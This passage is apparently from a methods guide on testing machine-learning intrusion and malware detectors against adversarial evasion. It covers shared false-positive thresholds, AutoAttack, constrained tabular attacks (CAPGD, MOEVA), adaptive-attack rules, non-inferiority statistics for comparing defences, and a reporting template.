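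Li and colleagues avoided this problem by setting all their malware detectors' thresholds on one shared set of benign files. Such a set has to be large, because ten false alarms among 1,000 benign flows are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, while 1,000 among 100,000 narrow the range to between 0.94% and 1.06%. The attacks must also target the new threshold. An attack that stops once the score drops below 0.5 will fail against a detector with a threshold of 0.3, even if a few more steps would have succeeded.

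### Four attackers for each detector

Adversarial examples computed for another model test only whether attacks transfer, so the tester has to create new attacks against each detector with its defence running. The table lists suggested attacks for each level of access.

| Attacker | Has access to | Attack on a neural network | Attack on decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and its defence | Gradient attack with constraints, then a search | Search that uses the trees' thresholds |
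| Transfer | Surrogate models | Gradient attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates | The same, plus attacks on surrogate trees |
| Score-based | The target's scores | Random or genetic search | Random or genetic search |
| Decision-based | The target's labels | HopSkipJump, with constraints | HopSkipJump, with constraints |

Testing a defended model with only ordinary surrogates would make it look safer than it is. Djilani and colleagues examined the 20 top-ranked ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of the designers had explored how their choices might help black-box attackers. A tester should therefore train at least one surrogate using the same method as the new defence.

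The tester should then combine the attacks flow by flow, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If a gradient attack gets 20 of 100 flagged flows past the detector and a transfer attack gets four others past, the white-box ASR is 24%, not 20%. The report should still give the separate figures, because the combined one could hide signs of gradient masking.

A single success rate is not enough for query attacks, because it doesn't show how quickly they succeed. Two detectors may each let 30% of flows through after 10,000 queries, but if the first lets most of them through within 100 queries and the second only after 9,000, the second gives a query monitor far more time to react. A plot of ASR against queries shows this difference. The two curves may cross, so the tester should choose the query budgets for the comparison in advance. The query count should include only queries to the live detector,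 because a white-box attacker can search on a private copy without sending any traffic.

### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it because many researchers had overestimated robustness by testing with a badly tuned PGD. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

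- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step twice the size of the perturbation limit and halves it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, described below.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square, the random search using scores, with 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

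The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Take the two-feature detector from the first section and multiply its weights and offset by 100. Every verdict stays the same, but the flood's $z$ rises from 0.8 to 80. The score is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and PGD can't move. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the model's raw class scores $z_i$:

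$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Another model used k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and was meant to mask gradients. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy, but accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient attack, 20.44% under Square, and 18.50% in the worst case over all four attacks.

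Much of this fails on an intrusion detector. DLR is undefined for a two-class detector because it needs a third-highest score. The version in AutoAttack, which targets one wrong class at a time, also needs the fourth-highest. A tester can instead attack the difference between the two class scores, which is $z$ for the two-feature detector. On decision trees, three of the four attacks have no useful gradient. Square still runs, but it changes square patches of neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring columns of a flow record may be unrelated. None of the four attacks preserves the relations between flow features.

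Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and later evaluations treat it as one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper proposes assembling the set of attacks automatically instead of choosing four by hand, as in AutoAttack.

### Attacks that respect feature constraints

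The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) is a closer equivalent for flow records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) proposes it as the minimal test for neural networks that classify tabular data. The tester specifies which features are fixed, the type and range of values each can take, and how the features relate. CAA then runs two attacks in turn.

The first, CAPGD, is a version of Auto-PGD that subtracts a penalty for each broken constraint $\omega$ from the loss:

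$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell\big(h(x),y\big) - \sum_{\omega} \text{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its loss. The penalty is zero when the flow obeys the constraint and otherwise measures how far the flow is from obeying it. For the rule that the shortest gap can't exceed the longest, a flow with a shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest gap of 24 could have a penalty of 2. After each step, CAPGD also recalculates any feature that an equation determines, such as the packet rate when the flow's duration changes.

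Where CAPGD fails, CAA runs MOEVA, a slower genetic search that evolves many altered copies of the input. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it can also test models other than neural networks, such as random forests.

Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on CTU, a dataset of normal and botnet traffic with 360 linear constraints. They attacked only botnet flows. The table gives the accuracy of five types of neural network on those flows.

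| Network | Unaltered flows | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

With the gradient attack alone, all five networks would have looked perfectly robust. The default search was also too short. RLN kept 94.0% accuracy under it, but less than 40% with twice as many iterations and 0% with ten times as many. Adversarial training raised RLN's accuracy at the default setting from 94.0% to 97.1%, but this is weak evidence of what the training achieved, because the undefended network's score reflected the short search.

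The same experiments show why the false-positive rate should be held constant. After adversarial training, TabNet recognised only 0.2% of unaltered botnet flows, down from 96.1%, while on a dataset of web addresses it recognised 99.5% of phishing addresses, up from 93.4%. These shifts could come largely from a change in how readily the network raises an alarm. The accuracies cover only the malicious class, so they don't show whether false positives changed too.

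Anyone using CAA to measure balance should run its two parts separately on every flow. One part, CAPGD, needs white-box access. The other, MOEVA, works by querying the model, according to *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the CAA paper. CAA's single result combines the two, so it can't show whether white-box or black-box robustness has changed.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) provides a public library built on CAA, with over 200 trained models, seven ways of making them more robust, and five applications in finance, healthcare and security. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to a newer kind of large pretrained model and adds a baseline "identity attack" that leaves the data unchanged. These tools save a lot of work, but they alter features rather than packets. A flow that satisfies all 360 constraints may still not correspond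 to any sequence of packets, so the tester should rebuild and replay a sample of the successful flows.

### Attacks designed for the defence

No ready-made set can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. The paper draws these rules from the 13 cases:

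1. Start with the simplest attack, usually gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add complications only when it fails.
2. Attack the whole defence at once where possible, including any step that alters the input.
3. Find the one or two components on which the defence depends, and target those.
4. Change the goal if that makes the search easier. To get past a tampering detector, for example, make the input produce the same internal outputs as an ordinary input from another class.
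5. Use a loss whose best value really means success.
6. Try several search methods. A black-box attack sometimes beats a gradient attack even with full access to the model.
7. If the defence includes adversarial training, train with a strong attack, because otherwise the combination may be less robust than adversarial training alone.

The fifth rule is easy to break when testing an adaptive defence. Suppose a system blocks a flow if either its malicious score or its suspicion score exceeds 0.5. An attacker who minimises the sum of the two scores prefers a flow with scores of 0 and 0.6 to one with 0.45 and 0.45. The system blocks the first flow and passes the second, so even a perfect search would choose the blocked flow. Minimising the larger of the two scores avoids this.

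For defences with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and, in the Square attack, accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A report should therefore describe the failed attacks as well as the most successful one, so that readers can judge how hard the tester tried.

### "Competitive" needs a margin

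Researchers often call a new defence competitive against black-box attacks when its result is close to that of an existing one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority claim: the new defence is worse by less than a fixed margin, if it is worse at all. The data support the claim when the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in attack success rate (ASR), new defence minus existing one, lies below that margin.

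Suppose a tester attacks 500 flows on an old defence and 500 different flows on a new one, with an ASR of 20% on the old and 22% on the new. The margin is 3 points. The interval for the difference is

$$0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{500}+\frac{0.22\times 0.78}{500}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.05$$

or about −3 to +7 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and a careless report might call the defences equivalent. But the new defence could be 7 points worse, so the test doesn't support the claim.

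If both true rates were 20%, an 80% chance of meeting the margin would require about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.20\times 0.80+0.20\times 0.80)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

flows per defence. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Attacking the same flows on both defences needs far fewer. Some flows are easy to disguise and others are hard, whatever the defence, and a paired comparison removes this variation. Only flows with different outcomes on the two defences count as evidence of a difference. Suppose the 500 shared flows turn out like this:

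| | Evades the old defence | Caught by the old defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evades the new defence | 85 | 25 |
| Caught by the new defence | 15 | 375 |

The rates are still 20% and 22%, but only 40 flows, or 8%, have different outcomes. The paired interval runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 points, half as wide as before. It still misses the 3-point margin. With equal true rates and the same 8% disagreement, however, the number of flows needed is

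$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 700$$

The saving depends on how often the outcomes agree. If success on one defence were independent of success on the other, the outcomes would differ on 32% of flows, and the formula would again give 2,800.

To pair ASRs, the tester needs flows that both detectors flagged before the attack, like the common malware set of Li and colleagues. Such a set can be small. Their smallest had 54 files, which gives an ASR of 20% a margin of error of about 11 points. The tester can instead keep every malicious flow and count one as missed if the detector missed it either before or after the attack. A defence then can't look better by catching only the easy flows before the attack.

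These calculations assume that the flows are independent. A port scan produces thousands of similar flows, and the tester may learn little more from 700 of them than from one. Sampling whole attack episodes and basing the interval on those is safer. The intervals also don't include random variation between training runs, so the tester should train each defence several times and report the spread of results.

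A balanced defence has to meet the margin for every black-box attack. With three attacks and an 80% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all three is only 51% if the results are independent. Restoring that chance to 80% would take about 1,040 paired flows instead of 700. The white-box result needs a different test because the claim there is an improvement. The defence passes that test if the whole interval for the change in ASR lies below zero.

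The margin within which a new defence counts as competitive should reflect the existing risk. An increase of three percentage points in attack success rate (ASR) is modest if the old defence has an ASR of 20%, but at 4% it would mean three-quarters more successful attacks. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would make the claim worthless, since almost any defence counts as competitive if the margin is wide enough.

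### Comparing 37 versions of one detector

Ponte and colleagues' September 2026 study of a layered malware detector is a good model for much of this protocol. They compared the standard detector with 36 filtered versions, which covered three designs with 12 filter settings each. They tuned every version to a false-positive rate of about 1%, then tested it against four attackers. One knew nothing about the detector, one knew the first layer's patterns, one knew the second layer's model, and one knew both.

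For each attacker, they counted a malware file as missed if any of that attacker's methods got it past the whole system. The resulting worst-case detection rate describes an attacker who always picks the best method for each file. They then plotted this rate against the average time per file and marked the Pareto front, the versions that no other version beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

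Testing many versions was useful because robustness peaked at an intermediate filter setting for all three filtered designs. A test of only the weakest and strongest filters would have missed these peaks. Ponte and colleagues recommend different versions to operators with different limits on training and running time.

Three changes would make the comparison stricter. First, the thresholds were chosen using the test results, and a separate set of benign files would be safer. Second, every attacker should have the same number of attempts. The two who knew the second layer's model had six sets of altered files each and the others had three, so the extra attempts may explain part of those two attackers' greater success. Third, some attacks should search against the complete system. None did, because each query would have meant waiting for the emulator.

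To measure the balance, a tester could plot each defence's detection rate under white-box attack against its rate under black-box attack, with every defence set to the same false-positive rate. Defences A (70% white-box, 80% black-box) and B (50% and 92%) from the previous section would both be on the Pareto front, because neither is better than the other on both measures. A third defence with 48% and 78% would not be on the front, because A is better on both.

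### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Features or packets the attacker may alter, limits, constraints, and the share of attacks that ended in impossible flows |
| False alarms | The common false-positive rate, and the number and source of benign flows used to set it |
| Unaltered traffic | Share of malicious flows caught before any attack |
| White-box attacks | ASR for each attack, including one designed for the defence, and the worst case per flow |
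| Transfer attacks | ASR for each surrogate, with its architecture and training |
| Query attacks | ASR against number of queries, separately for scores and labels |
| White-box gain | Change in worst-case ASR from the undefended model, with a 95% interval |
| Black-box margin | The margin, when and why the tester chose it, and the paired 95% interval for each attack |
| Sample | Number of malicious flows, attack episodes and training runs |
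| Failed attempts | Adaptive attacks that did not work, with their settings |
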